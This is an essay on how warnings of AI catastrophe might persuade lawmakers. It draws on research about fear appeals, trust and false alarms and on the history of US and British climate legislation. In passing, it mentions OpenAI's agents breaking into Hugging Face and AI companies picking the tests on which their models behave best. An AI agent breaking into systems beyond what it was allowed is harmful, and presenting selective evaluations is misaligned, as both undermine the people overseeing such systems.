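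Offering two sessions reduces the number of legislators needed. If attendance matched the Brazilian rate, researchers would have to invite about 2,700 legislators to get 1,030 into the two sessions. If they instead compared everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, the absentees would dilute the effect, and they would need about 6,200. However, the result of the two-session design would apply only to legislators willing to attend a session on AI.

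Legislators who share an office should go into the same group, because office-mates in Zelizer's study influenced each other. This would somewhat raise the number of attendees needed. Adding a third group that hears the risk briefing from an AI safety advocate would show whether it matters who gives the briefing, but would take about 515 more attendees.

If AI briefings were half as effective as Zelizer's, a single-bill trial would need about 3,700 attendees. At Brazilian attendance rates, researchers would have to invite more state legislators than the United States has. They could avoid this by including several AI bills in each state or by repeating the trial in a later session.

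## Experiments on alarming messages and credibility

The briefings in the field experiments were calm talks about ordinary policies. A warning that AI could kill everyone is frightening, and the fear might persuade listeners or make them stop listening. It might also make them trust the speaker somewhat less. Psychologists have tested frightening messages on tens of thousands of people, but nearly all were members of the public, many of them students, rather than lawmakers. On average, fear makes a message slightly more persuasive, and it seems to work better when the message also offers an action that would help.

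### How much fear persuades

A fear appeal is a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would be closer to its advice about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

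High levels of fear worked about as well as moderate levels in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect in either direction. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports a similar result. Telling 10,527 people that scientists agree humans are changing the climate corrected many misperceptions, but adding that scientists also agree it is a crisis had no further benefit. A witness who has already explained how AI could cause mass deaths may therefore gain little by also describing extinction.

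The advice in the message seems to matter more. According to the extended parallel process model, an influential theory, frightened people consider whether the recommended action would protect them and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they act to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce the fear, perhaps by ignoring the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages offering either kind of reassurance had about twice the effect of messages offering neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, later examined the two kinds separately, using 158 comparisons and 19,736 people.

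| Reassurance in the message | Effect with it | Effect without it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action works, or you can do it, or both | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| The action works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| You can do it | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Only the claim that the action works made a difference. For example, one message in the health studies described the dangers of tetanus and then explained that a vaccine is the best way to prevent it.

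This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of it comes from comparisons between experiments, and the experiments with reassuring messages may have differed in other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one study that varied the two kinds of reassurance independently. The results also contradicted the strong version of the theory, in which fear without a remedy backfires. Messages without any reassurance still had a small positive effect, as did messages that cast doubt on the remedy.

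For a lawmaker, the equivalent of the vaccine is a bill that would reduce the danger. Senator Kennedy asked for this in May 2023 when he told witnesses to name two or three rules. This evidence suggests that his question gave them a better chance to persuade than Senator Blumenthal's question about nightmares. Evan Hubinger's statement in September 2026 did the opposite by combining an estimate of the odds of extinction with the news that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

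Health messages made up 80 percent of Bigsby and Albarracín's sample, and a person can get vaccinated without anybody else's agreement. Their 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics had an average effect of 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average of 0.24 for a similar category. They also found 0.14 for samples of the general population and 0.34 for university students, but these two estimates are so imprecise that the true effects could be equal. AI catastrophe is much more like climate change than like tetanus, so the headline average of 0.29 is probably too high for it.

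### Whether doom messages backfire

The best-known evidence that frightening messages backfire comes from two small experiments on climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly. News of a disaster that will hurt innocent people threatens this belief, and those who hold it may protect it by denying the disaster.

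In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read articles that began with the same facts about global warming. Half read an ending about apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one about possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. But the endings differed in whether they offered solutions as well as in how gloomy they were, so a gloomy article that also offered a solution might not have increased scepticism.

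In the second experiment, half of the 45 volunteers first unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing, a task meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. All of them then watched a video that used children in danger to represent the threat to future generations. The group that did the task was 29 percent more sceptical about global warming and 21 percent less willing to reduce its emissions, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Since everybody saw the same video, the experiment tested the proposed mechanism but did not compare a dire message with a mild one.

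An experiment with 45 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals. Willer and Feinberg later accepted the general criticism. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people.

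Both also worked on a much larger test of climate messages in general. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first repeated three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they were persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations. These small effects are a good reason to distrust a dramatic result from 45 volunteers, though they don't establish how well doom messages in particular work.

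The most informative test of gloom covered 59,440 people in 63 countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned them to one of 11 exercises or to a passage of literature. One exercise was a doom message, which told readers that if they worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas, "you are barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" (quoted by the website Resilience). Its effects depended on what the researchers measured:

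- It raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 percent, more than any other exercise.
- It appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned for a reforestation charity by doing a tedious number-screening task.
- It lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. Some of the negative effects remained after Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for how long the exercises took, but they could not tell whether gloom had made people feel that planting trees was pointless.

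If the pattern applies to AI, people would readily repeat alarming testimony but be less likely to do anything difficult in response. Quoting a frightening line in a press release is about as easy for a lawmaker as sharing a post. Losing support among doubters would matter more in a legislature than in a survey, because whether a bill passes often depends on members who are not yet convinced.

Cheerful messages may not be a good substitute for alarming ones. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 US residents, and The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) credits the positive ones with driving collective action. But when *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined studies of hope and climate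 engagement, messages designed to raise hope increased engagement by only 0.08 standard deviations. People who felt hopeful because they thought they could act were more engaged, while those who felt hopeful because they thought climate change wasn't a problem were less engaged. A witness who reassures lawmakers that the companies have AI under control would encourage the second kind of hope.

### What advocacy and uncertainty do to trust

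Scientists who warn about AI often call for a particular law as well, and some worry that this makes them look like campaigners. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* They showed each of 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a social media post by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from reporting a finding to demanding a specific policy. The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on power plants' carbon emissions. Trust in climate scientists in general was about the same in all six groups.

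So advocacy alone did not lower the scientist's credibility. People may have disliked nuclear power, or thought that a climate scientist knows about emissions but not about the best way to generate electricity. If expertise was the reason, an AI researcher who asks for safety tests would be more credible than one who asks for a particular kind of export control. The experiment could still have missed some loss of credibility, because with about 200 people in each group it would reliably detect only a loss of roughly 0.28 standard deviations or more. A single post from a stranger is also a mild form of advocacy compared with years of campaigning against an industry.

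Presenting the other side may make a speaker more credible. The research plan *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* cites a 2023 study in which people credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists gave arguments on both sides. Most witnesses who warn of AI catastrophe could do this easily, since the main objections are well known.

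Experts who admit uncertainty lose less trust than many fear, if they express it with numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more.

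Nobody knows how wide the range of uncertainty around estimates of AI risk should be. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave Americans forecasts of sea-level rise. Stating a best and a worst case along with the forecast increased trust in scientists. The benefit disappeared when the text added that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. An honest witness on AI has to make a similar admission. The experiment suggests that this would cancel the benefit of giving a range, which is a small loss for the sake of honesty.

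### False alarms and missed dates

Weather forecasters worry that people stop listening after too many false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths. The areas may have differed in other ways, but the obvious explanation is that residents had learned to ignore warnings.

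*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions in a controlled setting. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that sometimes proved unnecessary. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing helped more. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

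Stating a probability also protects a forecaster's credibility. Suppose a lawmaker thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, meaning their stated probabilities are right, or an alarmist who warns of events that have only a 1 percent chance of happening. If the forecast date passes without the event, Bayes' rule gives the lawmaker's new confidence in the forecaster.

| Stated chance of the event by the date | Chance of a quiet outcome if the forecaster is reliable | Confidence that the forecaster is reliable, starting from 50% |
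|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | About 5% |
| 50% | 50% | About 34% |
| 10% | 90% | About 48% |

Someone who said that a disaster was nearly certain by the end of 2028 would lose almost all credibility if none occurred by then. A 10 percent warning should cost the forecaster almost no credibility in the same situation, because even a reliable forecaster's 10 percent warnings come to nothing about nine times in ten. About 31 independent warnings of 10 percent would all have to come to nothing to do as much damage as the one failed prediction of near certainty.

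Real audiences are less careful. Many people will remember that an expert predicted doom but forget the number, so a 10 percent warning can look like a false alarm after a few quiet years. A year in a headline makes this worse. Some readers will treat the year in the title of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast *AI 2027* as a deadline, whatever probabilities the text gives. Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. If it isn't, the calculation suggests a real but moderate loss of trust, and opponents will probably present the forecast as a plain failure.

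A low-probability warning is hard to prove wrong, so a sceptic can reasonably ask what would count as evidence against it. A forecaster who correctly predicted extinction would also gain no credibility, because nobody would be left alive. Forecasters can build a record by making smaller predictions that lawmakers can check, as Dario Amodei did in 2023 about biological weapons.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

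Critics of extinction warnings often argue that they draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this distraction argument from newspaper articles, a *Nature* editorial and a blog post by David Thorstad. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

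1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies frame the discussion around future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

If all this is true, the argument goes, the talk distracts from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but reply that there is a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that many academics and others without corporate interests signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. These are fair points, though one of the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, which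 campaigns on AI risk. The points also leave open whether a particular company uses talk of the future to avoid questions about the present, which it could do even if most people who warn of extinction are sincere.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw public attention away from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

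This is good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee day spent on superintelligence can't be spent on biased hiring software. But in the 2023 Senate hearings, senators who heard about extinction kept asking about jobs and elections, which suggests that attention often shifts from catastrophic risks to more immediate ones. A legislature could also address both in one bill, for instance by requiring model testing and incident reporting.

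### A survey before and after a talk about extinction

There is much less evidence about whether people accept the extinction argument itself. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what 89 of the roughly 180 attendees thought before and after the event.

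Before the talk, the median answer was that unimpeded AI development had a 40 to 60 percent chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. Afterwards, it was 60 to 80 percent. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. How much people's answers changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
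|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters polled on the same statement in 2023. There was no control group, so nobody knows how answers would have changed after an evening on some other aspect of AI. People may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. One of the two people who reported the results also gave the talk.

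If the talk merely put pressure on people to agree, one might expect experts to feel some of it too, but none of them raised their estimate. A simpler explanation for the difference between the groups is that newcomers had more to learn. The survey included only ten self-described experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, so it can't show that hearing the argument makes experts less worried. Many lawmakers know about as much as the newcomers did, but unlike the newcomers, they didn't choose to attend the talk.

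### How people hear "10 percent"

Specialists who put the risk of extinction at 10 percent usually mean that it is an emergency. If the risk is spread evenly over a decade, it comes to about 1 percent a year. American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of roughly one chance in 10,000 a year for serious damage to a reactor's core, an accident that might kill nobody. A 10 percent chance that everyone alive will die amounts, on average, to about 800 million deaths.

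Other people may find the same figure reassuring, because it leaves a 90 percent chance that nothing so terrible will happen. Kestin and Soares labelled answers from 5 to 20 percent "unlikely" in their survey, a range that could include Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent. The word is accurate for a 10 percent chance, but few people would use it if that were the chance of their plane crashing.

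The figure also loses precision as people report it and respond to it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published after Hubinger's statement, began by saying that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade, a phrase that would also cover a chance of one in a billion. President Trump's reply that the danger was a "hoax" dropped the probability altogether and treated the warning as simply true or false.

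Comparing experts' estimates of the chance of AI doom doesn't help a newcomer much. At the extremes of Axios's list, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate too, told CNN that anybody who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Another specialist would take this as a normal admission of uncertainty, but a lawmaker looking for a reason to do nothing could quote it to dismiss the estimates.

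The way a risk is expressed can change even professionals' decisions. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of the clinicians told that the patient had a 20 percent chance of being violent, 21 percent refused, compared with 41 percent of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent. The second wording probably made clinicians picture actual violent patients. People warning about AI can't honestly use that wording, because there are no similar civilisations in which to count catastrophes, but they can describe a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, before giving an estimate.

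### From the public to lawmakers

The finding most likely to carry over to AI risk is that messages change responses that take little effort more than those that require money or more effort. In the climate experiments, people became more willing to share a post or agree with a statement but gave no more money or effort. Politicians behaved similarly in the climate webinar experiment by Pereira and colleagues, where a scientist's invitation raised interest but did not increase pledges.

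A remedy would probably also matter to lawmakers, whose job is to choose between remedies. They would probably care more than the public about whether they can carry it out. Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people they could follow the advice added nothing, but most of the advice concerned personal health. Getting a bill past a Senate filibuster is much harder than making a vaccine appointment, and a senator who sees no way to pass a bill may not pursue it, however well it would work.

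Results about trust are the hardest to apply to legislatures. A person in a survey never encounters the fictional climate scientist again and has no reason to remember him. Committee staff may call the same AI researcher every year and can check the transcript for what the researcher predicted last time. If a predicted date passes without the event, the researcher could therefore lose more credibility in a legislature than these experiments suggest, and a correct forecast could also earn the researcher more.

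## Climate hearings from 1988 onward

On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. His forecasts were broadly right but predicted somewhat too much warming. Within two years, the Senate voted for more climate research, but Congress took 34 years to pass a large law to cut emissions and undid part of it three years later.

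### What Hansen was 99 percent sure of

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made four claims with different degrees of confidence:

- The earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time in about 100 years of measurements. He presented this as an observation.
- The warming of the past 30 years was a real trend and not chance. He put his confidence at 99 percent.
- The greenhouse effect was causing the warming. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" but gave no figure.
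- The greenhouse effect was already making extreme summers more likely. This came from a computer model, and he said that nobody could blame a specific drought on it.

The 99 percent figure came from comparing the warming with the normal year-to-year variation in global temperature. Hansen (2021) explains in a draft chapter of his memoirs, *1988*, that yearly temperatures typically differed from their average by 0.13°C. The warming was 0.4°C, about three times as much, and he put the odds of that happening by chance at about 1 percent.

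This doesn't make the trend 99 percent certain, because its probability also depends on how plausible a trend was beforehand. A senator who had given a trend a 10 percent chance should have raised that to about 92 percent. Hansen had grounds for starting much higher, since physics predicted warming of roughly the observed size.

Press accounts soon attached the 99 percent figure to stronger claims than Hansen had made. According to the source notes to the book *The Parrot and the Igloo*, the next day's *New York Times* described Hansen as 99 percent certain that carbon dioxide and other gases were causing the warming. Twenty years later, *Columbia Magazine*'s "Hansen to Congress" described him as 99 percent certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

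Hansen was also ahead of many colleagues in saying that human-made warming had been detected. He recalls that when an official at a NASA meeting that morning said "no respectable scientist" would make that claim, he replied that he knew a scientist who was about to.

### Heat, cameras and a disputed story about windows

Hansen had testified to the same committee in November 1987, and hardly anyone noticed. He and others concluded that a hearing on global warming should take place in summer. By June 1988 much of the country was in drought, a presidential campaign was under way, and Washington was at or near 100°F. Senator Timothy Wirth of Colorado, who organised the hearing, moved Hansen up to speak first, reportedly in case the television crews left early.

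Wirth said in Frontline's *Timothy Wirth*, a 2007 interview, that his office had asked the Weather Bureau for the hottest day of the summer and that they had opened the hearing room's windows the night before so the air conditioning wouldn't cool the room. He retracted the story in 2015, when the Washington Post examined it. Fox News' *Kerry accused of exaggerating role as senator in early global warming hearings* reports the Post's conclusion that often-told details of the hearing were false.

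The notes to The Parrot and the Igloo defend the original version, partly because the climatologist Stephen Schneider described the choice of date in a 1989 book. His account supports the story about the date reasonably well, but the one about the windows depends mainly on Wirth, who withdrew it.

The two hearings make a rough natural experiment. They had the same witness, committee and subject, but the June hearing led the news. The weather was probably the main reason, though Hansen may also have made his case more forcefully in June. *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969–2005* (Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz, 2011) studied a much longer period and found that indicators of the problem, prominent international events and new climate science all influenced how much attention the issue got from the media and Congress.

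The heat also distorted coverage of Hansen's testimony. The Associated Press correctly reported that he did not blame the 1988 drought on the greenhouse effect (Associated Press, 2018, reprinting the original report), but according to Hansen, most outlets reported that he did. He had contributed to the error by speculating about why his model produced hot, dry summers in the Midwest and Southeast. Jerome Namias, a leading weather forecaster, was furious, and Hansen later agreed that the speculation was a mistake because it distracted from conclusions he was sure of.

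### How the forecasts turned out

Hansen showed the committee three scenarios. Scenario A continued "business as usual", scenario C assumed "draconian emission cuts", and scenario B lay between them. *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a RealClimate page written by climate scientists and updated in January 2026, gives the warming since 1984.

| | Warming per decade | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
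| Scenario A | 0.35°C | 52% too high |
| Scenario B | 0.29°C | 26% too high |
| Scenario C | 0.15°C | 35% too low |
| Observed | 0.23°C | |

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, covered only 1988 to 2017 and found that scenario B overestimated warming by about 54 percent. They attribute much of the error to the scenario's assumptions about future pollution. The heating effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences grew 27 percent faster in scenario B than in reality, especially because of methane and the family of chemicals that includes CFCs. After adjusting for this difference, the model still warmed about 21 percent too much for a given amount of heating, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements. One of the researchers works at Hansen's old institute, but they published their code and data.

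Critics have often judged Hansen by scenario A. His scientific paper called scenario B perhaps the most plausible, but he didn't tell the senators this in his oral statement. A senator who heard scenario A described as "business as usual" could reasonably have taken it as the forecast, and it was about 50% too high. Hansen could have avoided much of this dispute with one sentence about which scenario he expected.

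He also predicted that 1988 would be the warmest year on record unless there was an improbable cooling. Senators could check this within months, and it proved correct.

### The White House rewrites a witness

Hansen was a federal employee, so the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviewed his testimony. It made few changes in 1988. In May 1989, before a hearing chaired by Senator Al Gore of Tennessee, it demanded three:

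- A new paragraph, written as if by Hansen, calling his results on droughts and storms "estimates from evolving computer models" rather than reliable predictions.
- A new sentence saying that nobody knew how much nature and human activity each contributed to the growth of greenhouse gases. After Hansen objected, the office exempted CFCs, which have no natural source.
- A rewritten sentence on policy. Hansen had said that many ways of reducing carbon dioxide made economic sense regardless of the greenhouse effect. In the new version, any such policy *should* make sense regardless of it.

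Hansen faxed Gore's office before the hearing and suggested that Gore ask about the first change. In the transcript, *Climate Surprises* (Hansen, 1989), Gore asks Hansen why he is contradicting himself and remarks that he thinks he knows the answer. Hansen replies that he did not write the paragraph. The transcript doesn't show that Hansen had proposed the question.

Hansen was more careful than his ally Gore. He accepted that officials could review statements of policy and conceded that the sentence about natural and human causes was scientifically correct, although he would not have added it. When Gore accused the administration of being afraid of the truth, Hansen said, "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion." The Christian Science Monitor's *Stop Playing Global-Warming Word Games* also took a middle position, arguing that Hansen claimed more certainty than the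 science justified but that the budget office should not have put words in his mouth.

The censorship led the evening news, and the science got little attention. In *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, Hansen (2024) partly blames his own presentation for this. He had held up a Christmas tree bulb of about one watt to represent the extra heating on every square metre of the planet. That is a great deal of energy to a physicist, but others told him afterwards that the public probably wondered why anyone was worried about a tiny bulb.

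The practice continued under later presidents. In 2007 the head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted 12 pages of testimony on climate and health, and the budget office cut them to six, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007).

### Two unanimous votes

By September 1988, members of Congress were already introducing "reams of legislation" to reduce emissions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Wirth's bill had about 18 cosponsors and called for a 20 percent cut by 2000. Congress did not enact that target, and the table shows what it did instead.

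| Date | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| February 6, 1990 | Senate passes the Global Change Research Act | 100–0 |
| July 25, 1997 | Senate adopts the Byrd–Hagel resolution | 95–0 |
| June 26, 2009 | House passes a cap on emissions | 219–212 |
| July 22, 2010 | Senate leader abandons the cap | No vote |
| August 2022 | Congress passes the Inflation Reduction Act | Senate 51–50, House 220–207 |
| July 2025 | Congress repeals or shortens many of its tax credits | Senate 51–50, House 218–214 |

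The U.S. Congress's *Global Change Research Act of 1990* (1990) set up a federal research programme and required an assessment of climate change for Congress at least every four years, according to Voteview's *101st Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1990). The president signed it that November. The programme still exists, but the act didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

Wirth, who organised Hansen's hearing, told Frontline that there was "a direct line" from it to the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, the Energy Policy Act of 1992 and that year's climate treaty. This probably gives the hearing too much credit, since by his own account the Republicans who worked on these laws cared more about energy policy than about the climate.

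The next unanimous vote, in 1997, went the other way. Senators Robert Byrd, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, wanted to limit what American negotiators could accept at the coming climate talks in Kyoto. Their resolution, as described in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* (1997), opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to cut emissions unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period.

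The resolution was not binding and had 65 sponsors, according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997). Wirth, who had left the Senate and become a negotiator, said he did not take it very seriously. But after the Senate passed it 95 to 0, President Clinton had little reason to submit the Kyoto treaty for a vote, and he never did.

In the resolution, the U.S. Senate objected that exempting developing countries was "inconsistent with the need for global action on climate change", but it did not deny the danger. Senators could accept the warning and still reject the proposed remedy, much as some members of Congress now accept that AI is dangerous but won't restrain American companies while China continues developing AI.

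### The cap that failed and the subsidies that passed

The 2009 bill would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. It was the first economy-wide limit on greenhouse gases to pass either chamber of Congress, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that 44 Democrats opposed it and eight Republicans supported it. If those eight had voted no, the bill would have lost 211 to 220.

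The bill never reached a vote in the Senate. Hulse and Herszenhorn (2010) reported in *Democrats Call Off Climate Bill Effort* that majority leader Harry Reid gave up on it in July 2010 and turned to narrower measures on energy efficiency and an oil spill.

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, thought supporters of the cap-and-trade bill had relied too much on private deals. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation to fight global warming* (2013), the leading coalition of companies and environmental groups expected its business members to deliver Republican votes, because it could not count on Democrats from fossil-fuel states. Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* describes how opponents filled town hall meetings with protesters in the summer of 2009 while the bill's supporters hastily put together a public campaign.

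Her explanation is plausible but hard to separate from others. The economy was weak, health reform had used up much of Congress's time, and the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. More than two dozen Democratic senators had voted in April 2009 to rule out passing climate legislation with 51 votes, according to Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*.

Democrats used the 51-vote route in 2022 to pass the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in tax credits, for clean energy and electric cars. It had no national cap. Every Republican voted against it, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie in the Senate. Republicans used the same route in July 2025, when Vice President JD Vance broke a tie on a budget law that ended the credits for buying electric cars and set an earlier end date for the wind and solar credits. Credits for nuclear power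 and energy storage mostly survived.

### Britain's Big Ask

In Britain, the environmental group Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005, a campaign for a law that would bind governments to cut emissions every year. MPs from the three largest parties presented the campaign's draft bill to Parliament, and the campaign urged people to lobby their MPs. Eventually, 412 of the 646 MPs signed a motion in support. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, backed the campaign in 2006, and the Labour government announced its own bill that November.

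The House of Commons passed the Climate Change Bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to three. The Act set a binding target of cutting emissions by 80 percent from their 1990 level by 2050, with limits for each five-year period. It also created an independent committee to advise on the limits and report on progress, and the government has to respond to its reports. In 2019 a Conservative government raised the target to net zero.

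The campaign probably helped, but it had advantages that American campaigners lacked. A British government with a majority can usually pass its own bills, and in 2006 the two main parties were competing to look green. A European Union ambassador quoted in Scientific American said that conservatives in other countries accepted climate science, and that rejecting it seemed unique to America. Even the British agreement may not last, because the Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the act.

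### Making a lopsided field look even

After Republicans won Congress in 1994, sceptics of climate science got more chances to testify. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) traces how conservative think tanks promoted a small group of sceptical scientists between 1990 and 1997. It argues that this promotion, and the access to Congress that the new majority gave these scientists, were a major reason the United States did not ratify the Kyoto treaty. They can't be the whole reason, since no Democrat voted against the Byrd–Hagel resolution and many Democrats were worried about jobs.

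Inviting one witness from each side can badly misrepresent a field, even though it seems fair. Suppose 97 out of 100 experts agree, which is close to what surveys of climate scientists have found. Two experts chosen at random would disagree only about 6 percent of the time, but a hearing with one witness from each side always shows disagreement. A panel that reflected the field would have one dissenter among about 33 witnesses. A lawmaker who relied on hearings would think the field was evenly split, and more hearings of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

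The balance can be worse than even because the majority picks most of the witnesses. Samenow (2017) reported in *Unbalanced Climate-Change Hearing Proves Pointless* that witnesses chosen by the Republican majority dominated a House Science Committee hearing in March 2017 and argued about basic climate science. At another of the committee's hearings, the chairman, Lamar Smith, asked the mainstream witness no questions, according to Pacific Standard's *What It's Like to Defend Science Before the House Science Committee*.

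Witnesses can counter this by telling lawmakers how many other experts agree with them. Committees can also ask a scientific academy to assess the evidence before inviting individual experts.

In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld (2013) mapped who agreed with whom in congressional climate hearings. They found that the deepest divisions were over economic policy and how to regulate emissions, not over whether climate change was real, so disagreement about science may not be the main obstacle to climate policy.

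### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe run from negligible to near certainty, so a panel with one worried and one unworried expert may describe the field fairly well. Without more agreement among experts, it is premature to compare sceptics of AI catastrophe to climate sceptics, as advocates sometimes do. AI today is more like climate science in 1988, when Hansen was ahead of his colleagues. This similarity doesn't show that the worried experts are right, because most fields also have early alarmists who turn out to be wrong. Pairing opposing witnesses would still mislead lawmakers about narrower, well-established points, such as whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

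Hansen could also point to a century of temperature records. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI. A count of incidents depends on how many agents companies run and how many incidents they disclose. Regular reporting would gradually build such a record, as the carbon dioxide measurements that began in 1958 did for Hansen.

Measurements alone don't settle political arguments. At a Senate hearing he chaired, Ted Cruz, who has more recently led talks on an AI bill, displayed a chart of satellite data starting in 1998 and claimed there had been no significant warming in 18 years. AIP reports that a witness replied with a chart covering a longer period and said Cruz had picked a misleading one. An AI company could likewise choose the tests on which its models behave best.

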